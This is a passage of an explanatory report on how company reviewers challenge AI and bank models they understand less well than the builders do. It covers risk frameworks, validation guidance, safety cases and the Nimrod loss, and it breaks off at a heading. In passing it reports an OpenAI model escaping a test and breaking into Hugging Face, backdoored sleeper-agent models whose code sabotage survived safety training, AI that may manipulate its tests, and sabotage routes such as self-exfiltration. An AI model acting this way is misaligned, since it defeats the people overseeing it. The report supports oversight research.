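# How internal reviewers challenge AI systems they understand less well than the developers do

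## Who reviews AI systems inside a company, and what they do not know

Companies that build or buy AI systems usually ask some of their staff to check a system before and during its use. Banks did this with credit and trading models long before language models existed. AI laboratories do it with models that might help someone make a weapon or break into computers, or that might act against the company's instructions. In this report, builders are the people who develop a system, and reviewers are the employees whose job is to challenge the builders' claims. Reviewers usually know less about the system than the builders do.

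In an ordinary review, the builders of a new model might want to release it in two weeks. They have worked on it for months and hold the training records, which show what data went in, which runs failed, and what odd behaviour somebody noticed and how the team trained it away. The reviewer has a report that the builders wrote, with test scores and a page of known limitations, and a deadline for objections. She can ask questions, but she has to know which ones to ask, and the people who can answer them want to launch the model. If the builders left the odd behaviour out of the report, she has little chance of finding out about it.

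The difference between what builders and reviewers know about a system, in facts, skill, access and time, is the expertise gap.

### The three lines

Many large companies divide risk management into three lines. The first line is the builders and their managers, who are responsible for the risks of what they make. The second line is a risk function that supports the builders and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board of directors instead of to management. The board needs this because its outside directors work part-time and would otherwise hear about the company's risks only from the executives taking them.

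In a bank, the second line includes the validators, who carry out model validation, an independent check that a model is sound and fit for its use. Bank regulators expect "effective challenge" from them, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get changes made. Internal audit then checks whether the validators did their job, but does not validate the model again.

AI laboratories fit this scheme loosely. At OpenAI the nearest thing to a second line is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, describes as a cross-functional group of company leaders. Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests before deployment, and the group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can then decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper work, such as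 attacks by human experts or trials in a biology laboratory. A model over the threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could come about, which safeguards are meant to prevent it and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. The group is also expected to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, an instruction that a bank's validators would be unlikely to receive.

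These rules are changing. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In July, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would have to change. The old version was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed its Astra model in the framework's top category for cybersecurity risk.

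Accounts differ on who assesses risks below the advisory group. The *Financial Times* reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company says that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Senior staff in existing teams are now separately responsible for these subjects, which nobody disputes. That division could matter for review because some dangers involve more than one subject. The framework warns that a model good at both hacking and long independent work could defeat the monitoring the company relies on to track every other risk.

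The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists two Google DeepMind councils and one Google council among the bodies that may review the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. Before the general release of a model that has reached such a level, the appropriate body must find the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2025 the company extended the practice to some large deployments inside Google.

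### How Anthropic approves a risk report

Anthropic has documented its procedure in more detail than most companies. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The policy centres on risk reports, which assess the risks that the company's models pose and its safeguards against them. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. A model released between reports gets a separate analysis only if it is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed in public.

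Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks for internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and it usually asks trusted outsiders as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects directors.

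When the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves rather than just being told. Marginal risk is the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose.

The best feature of Anthropic's process is probably that objections travel with the report to everyone who decides or oversees, so a drafter cannot quietly remove one by rewriting the report. The weakness is that the drafters know the most, while the critics are whoever answers the request for comments, and they cannot block anything. Staff can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they like, but a poor judgement reached by the correct steps is not a breach. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its conclusions were right. *Anthropic’s RSP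 v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### What the expertise gap is made of

It helps to take the gap apart, since a cure for one part may do nothing for another.

Most obviously, reviewers may lack facts about the particular system. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information is both material to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate in a growing company. That is a fair reason, but it means that even an excellent engineer outside that group may lack a fact that the report's argument depends on, and training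 can't supply it.

Reviewers need general technical skill to judge whether a low test score means that a model is weak or that the testers did too little to draw out its ability. A reviewer who has never run such a test concludes that the model is weak. When Anthropic checked its own compliance in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). These included best-of-N sampling, where the tester takes many answers and keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, where the tester has the model reason step by step. Anthropic had disclosed the omission in its internal report and thought it unlikely that it had badly underrated its models, but such a disclosure is only useful to a reader who understands why the omission matters.

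Reviewers also need access to the model and to the computing power to run it. OpenAI's framework calls for dangerous-capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available tools. A reviewer who has only the customer product will run into refusals and may mistake them for inability. Monitoring a model takes computing power too. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use when they run. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company also paused many Astra workloads until it could move them into more secure environments. It sensibly gave safety work priority, but reviewers who need the developers' machines still have to wait for them.

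Written procedures cover time less than any other part of a review. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It made a firm classification on September 1, more than three weeks later, after further tests. Anthropic had the same problem on a smaller scale in 2024, when it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had made the tests better, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. More recently, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by November 30 the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

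A deadline can also favour the reviewers. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes immediately to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They may still understand very little by then, but under this rule that is a reason to stop, whereas a reviewer who runs out of time in the launch review described at the beginning has failed to object.

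### Where reviewers know more, and where nobody knows

Reviewers can also know things that developers don't. Developers are experts in training models, but not necessarily in what people could do with them. OpenAI has specialists in biology write its tests for biological weapons risk, and its Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent opinions from people who are not AI experts. A red team, a group that looks for failures by deliberately attacking or misusing a system, may well know more about how a filter breaks than the developer who designed it. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding as many ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October, using an automated system.

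A developer who knows only the definition of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could approve a risk that a company lawyer would question. That definition starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

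Builders do not fully understand their own systems either. They choose the data, the network's design and the training method, but training then produces billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote and that people can so far read only in part. The Hugging Face case shows how this can limit what reviewers learn. OpenAI had been monitoring the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and these did not include the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Because of that misjudgment, even a reviewer with complete access to the company's monitoring would have found no records on that model.

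OpenAI and Anthropic concede much of this in their own documents. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Its scaling policy also plans for a time when AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might manipulate the evidence. Reviewers can learn what the builders know from documents and briefings, but these cannot fill the gaps in the builders' own knowledge.

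People in banking and AI who have thought about this problem tend to favour one of five answers. The most direct is to hire and train reviewers until they are as skilled as the builders and can redo the important parts of the work. Another is to make the builders prove to a sceptical reader that the system is safe, and to count anything the reader cannot follow against the launch. Engineers with a background in security often prefer to test the system from outside, because they can attack it and measure what it does without knowing how it works. Some AI researchers want to give the less expert reviewer help from AI, such as models that criticise the evidence or argue opposite sides in front of her. Others think reviewers need authority rather than more knowledge, because a reviewer who can stop a launch and go straight to the board will get her questions answered.

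## The view that reviewers must be as expert as the builders

The most direct way to close the expertise gap is to hire reviewers who could have built the system themselves. US bank regulators have come close to asking for this. For fifteen years, their main text on model risk was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and usually called SR 11-7. It states that validators need "the requisite knowledge, skills, and expertise" and that a complex model may call for a high level of expertise. It doesn't state that validators must be as expert as the developers, but a complex enough model may require them to be.

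### Effective challenge

A model can harm a bank if it is wrong or if staff use it for a purpose it doesn't suit. Developers make many judgement calls, such as which data and method to use, and they are unlikely to see all their own mistakes. The model's users are not much of a check either. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed that users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A lending manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans will complain about a model that refuses too many applicants but not about one that accepts too many.

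The regulators therefore wanted someone else to provide effective challenge, which they said depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives improve when the reviewer works apart from the developers and her pay depends on the quality of her reviews. Competence means technical knowledge, modelling skill and a good knowledge of the business that will use the model. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the company and the support of senior managers. The St. Louis Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, warned in a set of slides that independence on the organisation chart is not enough. JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a faulty risk model before the bank's huge trading loss in 2012.

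The case for requiring competent reviewers rests largely on the regulators' statement that a model's developer is an important source of information, but not an objective one, and not one to rely on alone. A validator who can't analyse the model herself has few other sources.

### One credit model, step by step

Suppose a bank's developers have built a model that estimates how likely an applicant for a personal loan is to default within a year. They took 200,000 past loans and fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It gives a weight to each fact about the applicant, such as income, existing debt or missed payments, and adds up the weighted facts into a score z. The probability of default is then

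p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

so that a score of −3 means a risk of about 4.7%, and a score of −2 about 11.9%. The validator has the documentation, the data and the code.

She starts with the theory, or what the regulators call conceptual soundness, and asks why the developers chose these facts and this formula. In its plain form, logistic regression assumes that an extra $10,000 of debt adds the same amount to a rich applicant's score as to a poor one's. That may be false, and the documentation may not mention it, because people who use a method every day stop noticing what it assumes. The developers also had no repayment data on applicants whom the bank had turned away under its old rules, so the model's estimates for people like them are partly guesswork. The regulators expect a validator to compare the design with alternative theories and published research, which requires roughly the developers'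 training. A less expert validator can ask for a list of assumptions, but she will struggle to notice that one is missing.

Checking the data mostly takes patience more than statistics, and someone who knows lending may do it better than a statistician would. A validator can trace a sample of loans back to the original files, look for gaps, and ask whether the years covered include a recession. Suppose the model uses the number of phone calls between the bank and the customer, and this number predicts default very well. A validator who once worked in a branch would know that the count includes calls from the collections department, which start after the customer has stopped paying, so the model is partly using the results of missed payments to predict default.

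Many validators then rebuild the model from its documentation. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked for checks that the code is correct and that each component works as designed, and for extra analysis and testing where necessary. They did not list rebuilding as a separate step, but it is one thorough way to provide both. If the rebuilt model gives an applicant a risk of 4.7% and the bank's system gives 6.1%, then either the code or the documentation contains something the other leaves out. A competent junior analyst could rebuild a model this simple in a few days, provided the documentation is good. But a faithful copy also has the original's bad assumptions, so matching results would not reveal the debt problem or the missing applicants.

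She can also test the model without understanding much about how it works inside. She can raise an applicant's income slightly and see whether the predicted risk jumps, or try extreme values to find where the predictions stop making sense. She can also run the same 10,000 applicants through the model and a rival, perhaps a credit bureau's score, and compare the results. The comparison is easier to run than to judge, since a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and the regulators warned that close agreement can give a bank "a false degree of comfort". Two models fitted to the same boom years may well agree with each other and both be wrong when a recession comes.

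The last check is to compare forecasts with outcomes, which the regulators call back-testing when it uses a period not used to build the model. Suppose the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average risk of 3%, so the bank expected 300 defaults, but it counted 390. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 17, and the total would fall between 267 and 333 in roughly 95 years out of 100.

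Anyone who can follow that sum can raise the alarm, but the reviewer needs more than the sum to explain the result. Borrowers do not default independently, because a recession or a factory closure hits many of them at once, so the true range is wider than the sum gives. The 390 might reflect a bad year, a missing fact, or the false assumption about debt, and the bank would need a different remedy for each. She should also check whether the model ranked borrowers correctly, since it can get the total right while giving high scores to the wrong ones.

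A validator with modest statistics and a good knowledge of lending can therefore often tell that something is wrong without being able to tell what. She can back-test on past years before launch, but it takes at least a year to see how the loans that the new model approves turn out, and by then the bank has lent the money. Early signs such as missed first payments help a little. The theory check can find a bad assumption before the bank lends any money, but it requires more of a builder's skill than the other checks.

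### What the regulators changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and slightly strengthens the wording on competence, changing "informed parties" to "objective experts", but it drops most of the surrounding provisions.

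| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and standing and influence |
| Reviewers' pay and company culture | Both named as supports for honest review | No mention |
| Reviewers' powers | Explicit authority to challenge developers and take findings higher; control staff able to restrict a model's use | Enough standing and influence to bring about changes |
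| Regular review | At least once a year for each model | Timing varies with the model |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model | "Adequate" |
| Internal auditors' expertise | Sufficient knowledge of modelling concepts | No stated requirement |

The agencies also wrote that a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for not following the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the OCC handbook booklet on the subject. A validator who wants to hire a second statistician can no longer support her request with a fairly detailed list of what the regulators expect, and her managers can now reply that practices vary.

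The agencies now accept that for some models it may be more practical to measure which inputs drive the results, or to compare the model with others, than to evaluate its theoretical construction. Google, which sells AI services to banks, went further in a paper on the older guidance, arguing that extensive testing of outcomes should be the main evidence that an AI model is sound. Google has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its argument has some merit because a validator can't assess a theory that the developers never had.

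The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, but still covers other kinds of AI model. The agencies justify the exclusion by describing both as "novel and rapidly evolving", and they leave controls to each bank's own risk management. In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the two excluded kinds. The older guidance also fit poorly, because it covered only models with quantitative output, and a language model that drafts a letter to a borrower produces no number.

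### Where validation fails for a language model

Suppose the same bank buys a large language model to read each loan application and write a one-page summary for the loan officer. The validator tries to follow her usual steps.

The theory check fails first, because even the vendor's engineers can interpret only part of what the model learned in training. A validator could learn everything about the training method and still not know whether the model's summary will leave out an applicant's bankruptcy. Hiring a validator as expert as those engineers therefore doesn't make the check work.

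She can check almost none of the data, because she can't trace a large part of the internet back to its original files, and the vendor may not tell her what it used. A bank can't rebuild the model, since training it takes thousands of specialised chips. A laboratory that owns the chips and the code could in principle do it, but a second full training run just for the reviewers would be extremely expensive and would produce another network that nobody could interpret.

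She can still vary the inputs, for example by changing an applicant's name or putting the bank statement before the tax return, and see whether the summary changes. With the credit model, she could find the limits by setting income very high or very low. A paragraph of English has no highest or lowest value, and even a thousand successful tests are little evidence of how the model will handle a sentence that nobody tried. She can also compare the summary with one from a rival language model. But two good summaries can differ in every sentence, so someone has to judge them, and models trained on much the same text may omit the same thing.

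Outcome testing is the most reliable approach, as long as the system's job is narrow. A reviewer at a bank could take 1,000 old loan applications, ask experienced loan officers to list the facts that matter in each, and count how many of the system's summaries leave one out. If 12 do, the error rate is 1.2%, and she can argue about whether the bank should accept it. The test requires good loan officers but very little knowledge of machine learning. She has to repeat it whenever the vendor updates the model.

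This approach does not work for the dangers that worry AI laboratories. A bank can wait for a few hundred defaults and adjust, but nobody can back-test a forecast that a model will not help someone make a biological weapon. A laboratory has to rely on substitutes such as exams, simulated tasks and trials with volunteers. A credit model also behaves the same whether a validator or a branch manager runs it, but Anthropic warns in its scaling policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

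Expert reviewers are still useful, but they have to be good at designing experiments on a system that its builders don't fully understand, which is different from the expertise SR 11-7 mainly describes. Builders' skills are valuable for this because a good experiment often requires the reviewer to train a model.

### Anthropic's stress-testing team

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team fits this description. Led by Evan Hubinger, it looks for ways in which the company's alignment work, its effort to make models behave as intended, could fail. According to Filan (2024), episode 39 of the podcast AXRP, Hubinger is a research scientist who previously did theoretical alignment work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. He also lists OpenAI as a former employer. He started the team in early 2024 with Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid and looked for research scientists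 and engineers with strong backgrounds in machine learning engineering, whom Anthropic also needs to build its models.

The team's first mandate was to attack Anthropic's alignment techniques and evaluations, show by experiment how they could fail, and prove it if the company's plans were not going to work. The team would assess whether the tests required by the scaling policy and the promises attached to them were good enough, but would not run those tests itself. Validators in banks are also separate from the developers, though few get to question the bank's whole approach to risk.

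The job then grew to include reviewing reports about a model's capabilities or safeguards. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger explained that the 2024 version of the scaling policy required the company to seek feedback from internal teams on each report. That review was one of his team's core responsibilities. He called his team a "second line of defense" behind the staff who run the evaluations and build the safeguards.

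The team needs builders' skills for its research. It studies what it calls model organisms, which are models that it has deliberately trained to misbehave or has found misbehaving. The name comes from the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. For Sleeper Agents, the team trained models to insert security holes into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. It then gave these models the kind of safety training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, and the hidden behaviour survived. A reviewer who could only read reports might have asked whether safety training removes a hidden flaw, but could not have trained a model with such a flaw to test it.

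Hubinger sees two uses for such models. If Anthropic someday writes a convincing safety case for a very powerful system, reviewers can check whether the same argument would apply to a model known to be dangerous. If the company can't write one, the models give it concrete evidence for pausing. Because the researchers put the flaw there, the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

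The current scaling policy, version 3.4, is vaguer about who does the reviewing. Anthropic promises to seek "comprehensive internal feedback" on each risk report, but the policy does not name Hubinger's team or any other, and it sets no standard of skill for the employees who comment. Outside reviewers must have significant experience with evaluations for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, including, most importantly, knowledge of how such evaluations can mislead. They must also have no financial interest in the company and some reason to be candid. The written rules on competence and incentives are therefore stricter for outsiders than for the staff whose comments go to the chief executive every time.

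Anthropic may well still give the work to the stress-testing team, which has published criticism of the company's risk reports, but the policy would also let it assign the work to anyone available. A bank regulator in 2011 would probably have wanted the policy to name a team and describe what its members have to know.

### Scarce people and shared blind spots

Reviewers as skilled as the builders are hard to find and expensive to keep, because they can earn a builder's pay by building models, and many would enjoy that more. A company that insists on equal skill may end up with too few reviewers, for example two excellent ones for forty systems.

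The Federal Reserve and OCC partly answered this by letting banks match the depth of validation to a model's importance. They also accepted that developers may be the best people to do some of the validation, as long as an independent person reviews it critically and adds her own checks. That lets one good validator cover several models. A bank can also hire outside specialists to do most of the work, but the regulators wanted someone inside the bank who could understand and evaluate the results, so it still needs its own expert. At Anthropic, giving the stress-testing team its own research probably helps with recruitment, since a strong scientist is unlikely to want a job that consists entirely of commenting on other people's reports.

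Even reviewers as skilled as the builders would lack much of the builders' knowledge of the model. If twenty people work on a model for six months and two equally able reviewers then get two weeks, the builders have put in about 520 person-weeks and the reviewers four. The reviewers don't have to repeat all that work, because checking a claim is usually quicker than establishing it, and they can concentrate on the few claims that the launch depends on. An expert will choose those claims better than a novice, but she still depends on what the builders wrote down or are willing to tell her for most of what happened in those six months.

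A more awkward objection is that reviewers who are as expert as the builders may also think like them. They went to the same universities, read the same papers and perhaps worked in the same team last year. SR 11-7 told validators to check developers' judgement against published research and sound industry practice. That check is sensible, but it will miss any mistake that the whole field is making. In the credit example, a second statistician might simply have admired how well the phone calls predicted default.

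The regulators tried to guard against this by asking for alternative theories and for knowledge of the business. Hubinger's mandate addresses the same problem by making it the team's job to argue the pessimistic case, whatever its members privately expect. That should help with motivation, but it does less for blind spots, because people told to look for flaws still look where their training has taught them to look. A company that can afford only a few reviewers as expert as the builders would probably do best to have them design the experiments and to pair them with people who know something the builders don't, such as how loan officers work or how a virologist would read the model's answers.

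## The view that builders must prove their case to a sceptical reviewer

A company that cannot find enough reviewers as skilled as its builders can give the builders more of the work. The builders already know the system, so explaining why it is safe takes them much less effort than a reviewer would need to discover why it isn't. On this view, the builders may not launch until they have persuaded the reviewer, and anything the reviewer can't follow counts against them.

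If the builders carry the burden of proof, the reviewer with two weeks and a report by the builders no longer has to find a fault to stop the launch. She can stop it if she is still unconvinced when her time runs out.

British regulators have long put the burden of proof on operators in dangerous industries. The standard licence for a nuclear site requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, according to *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a guide for inspectors from the nuclear regulator, ONR. Offshore oil companies came under a similar rule after fire and explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares a safety case to a case in court, except that the activities it covers are "not presumed innocent until proven guilty".

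The view also assumes that a reviewer can check an argument she could not have written. This is clearly possible for some problems. Most people need a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 does. A safety argument is harder to check because the builders may have left out a danger, and no calculation will reveal the omission. Researchers have tested how well people judge arguments on subjects they know less about than the people arguing.

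### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Its writers start with one overall claim and split it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to settle with evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies several kinds of evidence, including test results, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement and explanations of how a model works internally.

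The Military Aviation Authority relies heavily on the work of Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. Kelly observed that people often concentrate on the evidence and neglect the argument. A laboratory makes this mistake when it publishes forty test scores and declares its model safe without explaining how the scores support that claim.

Suppose the bank that bought a language model to summarise loan applications asks its builders for a safety case. Their overall claim is that loan officers who use the summaries for personal loans will decide without a fact that matters in fewer than 0.5% of cases. They support it like this:

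| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model rarely leaves out a fact that matters | It left one out of 12 summaries in a test on 1,000 old applications | New applications will resemble the old ones |
| Loan officers notice most omissions | In a trial, officers noticed 30 of 40 omissions that the builders had planted | Real omissions are about as easy to notice as planted ones |
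| The bank will find out if the model gets worse | The builders repeat the test after every update | The vendor announces every update |

The model leaves a fact out of 1.2% of summaries, and officers miss a quarter of these omissions, so they decide without the fact in 0.3% of cases (1.2% × 25%), which is below the limit. The claim covers only personal loans because the builders tested nothing else. Kelly held that nobody can argue that a system is safe without stating what people will use it for.

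### Questions a non-specialist can ask

A reviewer who knows lending but no machine learning can make good use of this table. She might begin by asking what would change the conclusion. If officers noticed fewer than about 58% of omissions instead of 75%, the result would exceed 0.5%. The case therefore depends heavily on a trial with 40 planted omissions, and she should spend much of her time on it. She could ask whether the officers knew that somebody had planted errors, since people who expect errors look harder. She could also ask who chose what to remove, because an engineer might delete the applicant's income, which any officer would notice was missing, while the model is more likely to drop a co-signer's old debt.

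She can also ask what the builders did not test. Perhaps they left out scanned letters, joint applications, or days when an officer has sixty files to get through. A colleague who knows some statistics could tell her that 12 omissions in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of about 2.1%, which is just over the limit. Someone should also call the vendor to ask whether it really announces every update.

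The Military Aviation Authority suggests five plain questions for any safety case: what the system is and where people will use it, what could go wrong, how bad that could be, what anyone has done or could do about it, and what happens if it goes wrong anyway. It also lists faults that Britain's workplace safety regulator has found in poor cases, including assertions in place of reasoning, unstated or unjustified assumptions, and unidentified major hazards. A careful outsider can often spot a bare assertion, but a missing hazard is harder to spot. One remedy is to make the builders list what they left out. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's policy and the first risk report under it, proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered", with a reason for each omission.

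In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) described how Anthropic assessed the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would commit catastrophic sabotage. The company had expected to argue separately that the model was too weak to do it, that it had no intention of doing it, and that monitoring would stop it if it tried. These resemble three of the four kinds of argument that *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had proposed for advanced AI. None of the three was strong enough alone, so the team instead listed nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model stealing a copy of itself or tampering with safety experiments, and used a few dozen smaller claims to argue that each was unlikely.

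Most of the work was asking who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. A reviewer without a builder's training could ask these questions. The answers showed that a file permissions problem nobody had been tracking was critical to the argument for two or three of the nine routes.

Questions like these test the argument. They don't tell a reviewer whether the builders have reported all their results.

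### Why silence should count as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when a seller who knows more than the buyer will reveal everything. Suppose many builders have systems with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the reviewer knows that every builder has a score. Builders can hide their scores but not fake them. If the reviewer assumes silent builders have the average score, 50, everyone above 50 gains by disclosing. The builders who stay silent then average 25, so everyone above 25 discloses. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only a builder with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing it.

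The reviewer needs very little expertise to get developers to disclose their scores. She has to be able to verify a score she is shown and to assume the worst when she isn't shown one. An outside auditor can do the verifying, as Smith notes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of slides for a Stanford course.

But the builders and the reviewer also have to interpret the score in the same way. If the model scores low because the builders tested it half-heartedly, and the reviewer concludes that the model is weak, the builders can mislead her even after disclosing everything.

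Companies do not disclose everything, and *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains one reason. Managers can withhold information such as earnings forecasts because outsiders may not know whether they have it, and so can't assume that a silent manager is hiding something. Similarly, a builder who reports no result from an AI test may not have run it.

Suppose that half of the builders have no result, and that chance alone decides which half. Call the value that the reviewer gives to silence t. A builder with a score above t discloses it and a builder below t keeps quiet, so silence comes from two groups. The untested half have an average quality of 50. Of the tested half, a share t/100 stay silent, and their average is t/2. A reviewer who judges silence correctly sets t equal to the average of everyone who is silent:

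t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 41.4. Out of 1,000 builders, 500 have no result and about 207 are hiding a bad one. The reviewer can't tell these two groups apart, so a builder hiding a score of 10 gets credit for 41, as does an honest builder who never ran the test, for whom 50 would be fair. If 90% of builders had results, the reviewer would credit silent builders with only about 24, because a smaller share of them would have no result.

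If the reviewer has a log of which tests the builders ran, she knows which silent builders are hiding a score, even though she still can't see the scores. The earlier reasoning then applies to the builders who ran the test, and they disclose every score down to 0. She doesn't need to understand the test to read the log. The log should cover every run, because a builder who repeats a test ten times and reports only the best result may make the system look much better than it is. If the scores were random, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely, the best of ten would average about 91.

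However, the log gives builders a new incentive to skip tests they expect to do badly on. If an untested system gets credit for 50, a builder who expects a score of 20 will not run the test. In Dye's model, results are missing by chance, but a development team usually chooses its tests. The burden of proof removes this incentive if the reviewer treats a missing required test as a failure, whatever the reason. That is hard on a builder who ran out of time, but the builder can fix it by running the test.

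### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, re-entered the fuselage and touched a hot-air pipe. The aircraft's makers and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for it by 2005.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had written the first two parts of the aircraft's safety case. According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the company left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe was in both groups.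 At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left unfinished. The ministry's project team later rated the fire risk "tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company that was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors in the case. Its authors relied on a fire detection and suppression system in a part of the aircraft that had none. They believed the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, but crews used it routinely in flight. They estimated that a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the fleet had a leak about once a fortnight.

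It is hard to blame most of this on a lack of expertise among the reviewers. A mechanic at the Nimrods' home base could have corrected all three errors, but nobody there had helped with the safety case and very few knew that it existed. Someone with no engineering training could have asked how many hazards were still open. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's complaint that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". BAE benefited from staying silent because the reviewers took its silence as good news. A one-line count of unfinished hazards would have helped them, as a test log helps the reviewer in Dye's model.

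The worst problem was probably that everyone involved already believed the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for thirty years. The rules required the people responsible for the aircraft to prove it was safe, but the people applying the rules thought they were writing down what they already knew. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake if its staff start the safety case after the chief executive has announced the launch date.

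In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety". He complained of documents so long that they seemed designed for their "thud factor", consultants who had never seen the aircraft, and auditors who checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the case was any good. The ministry signed off the Nimrod case during a PowerPoint session.

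### Replies from supporters of safety cases

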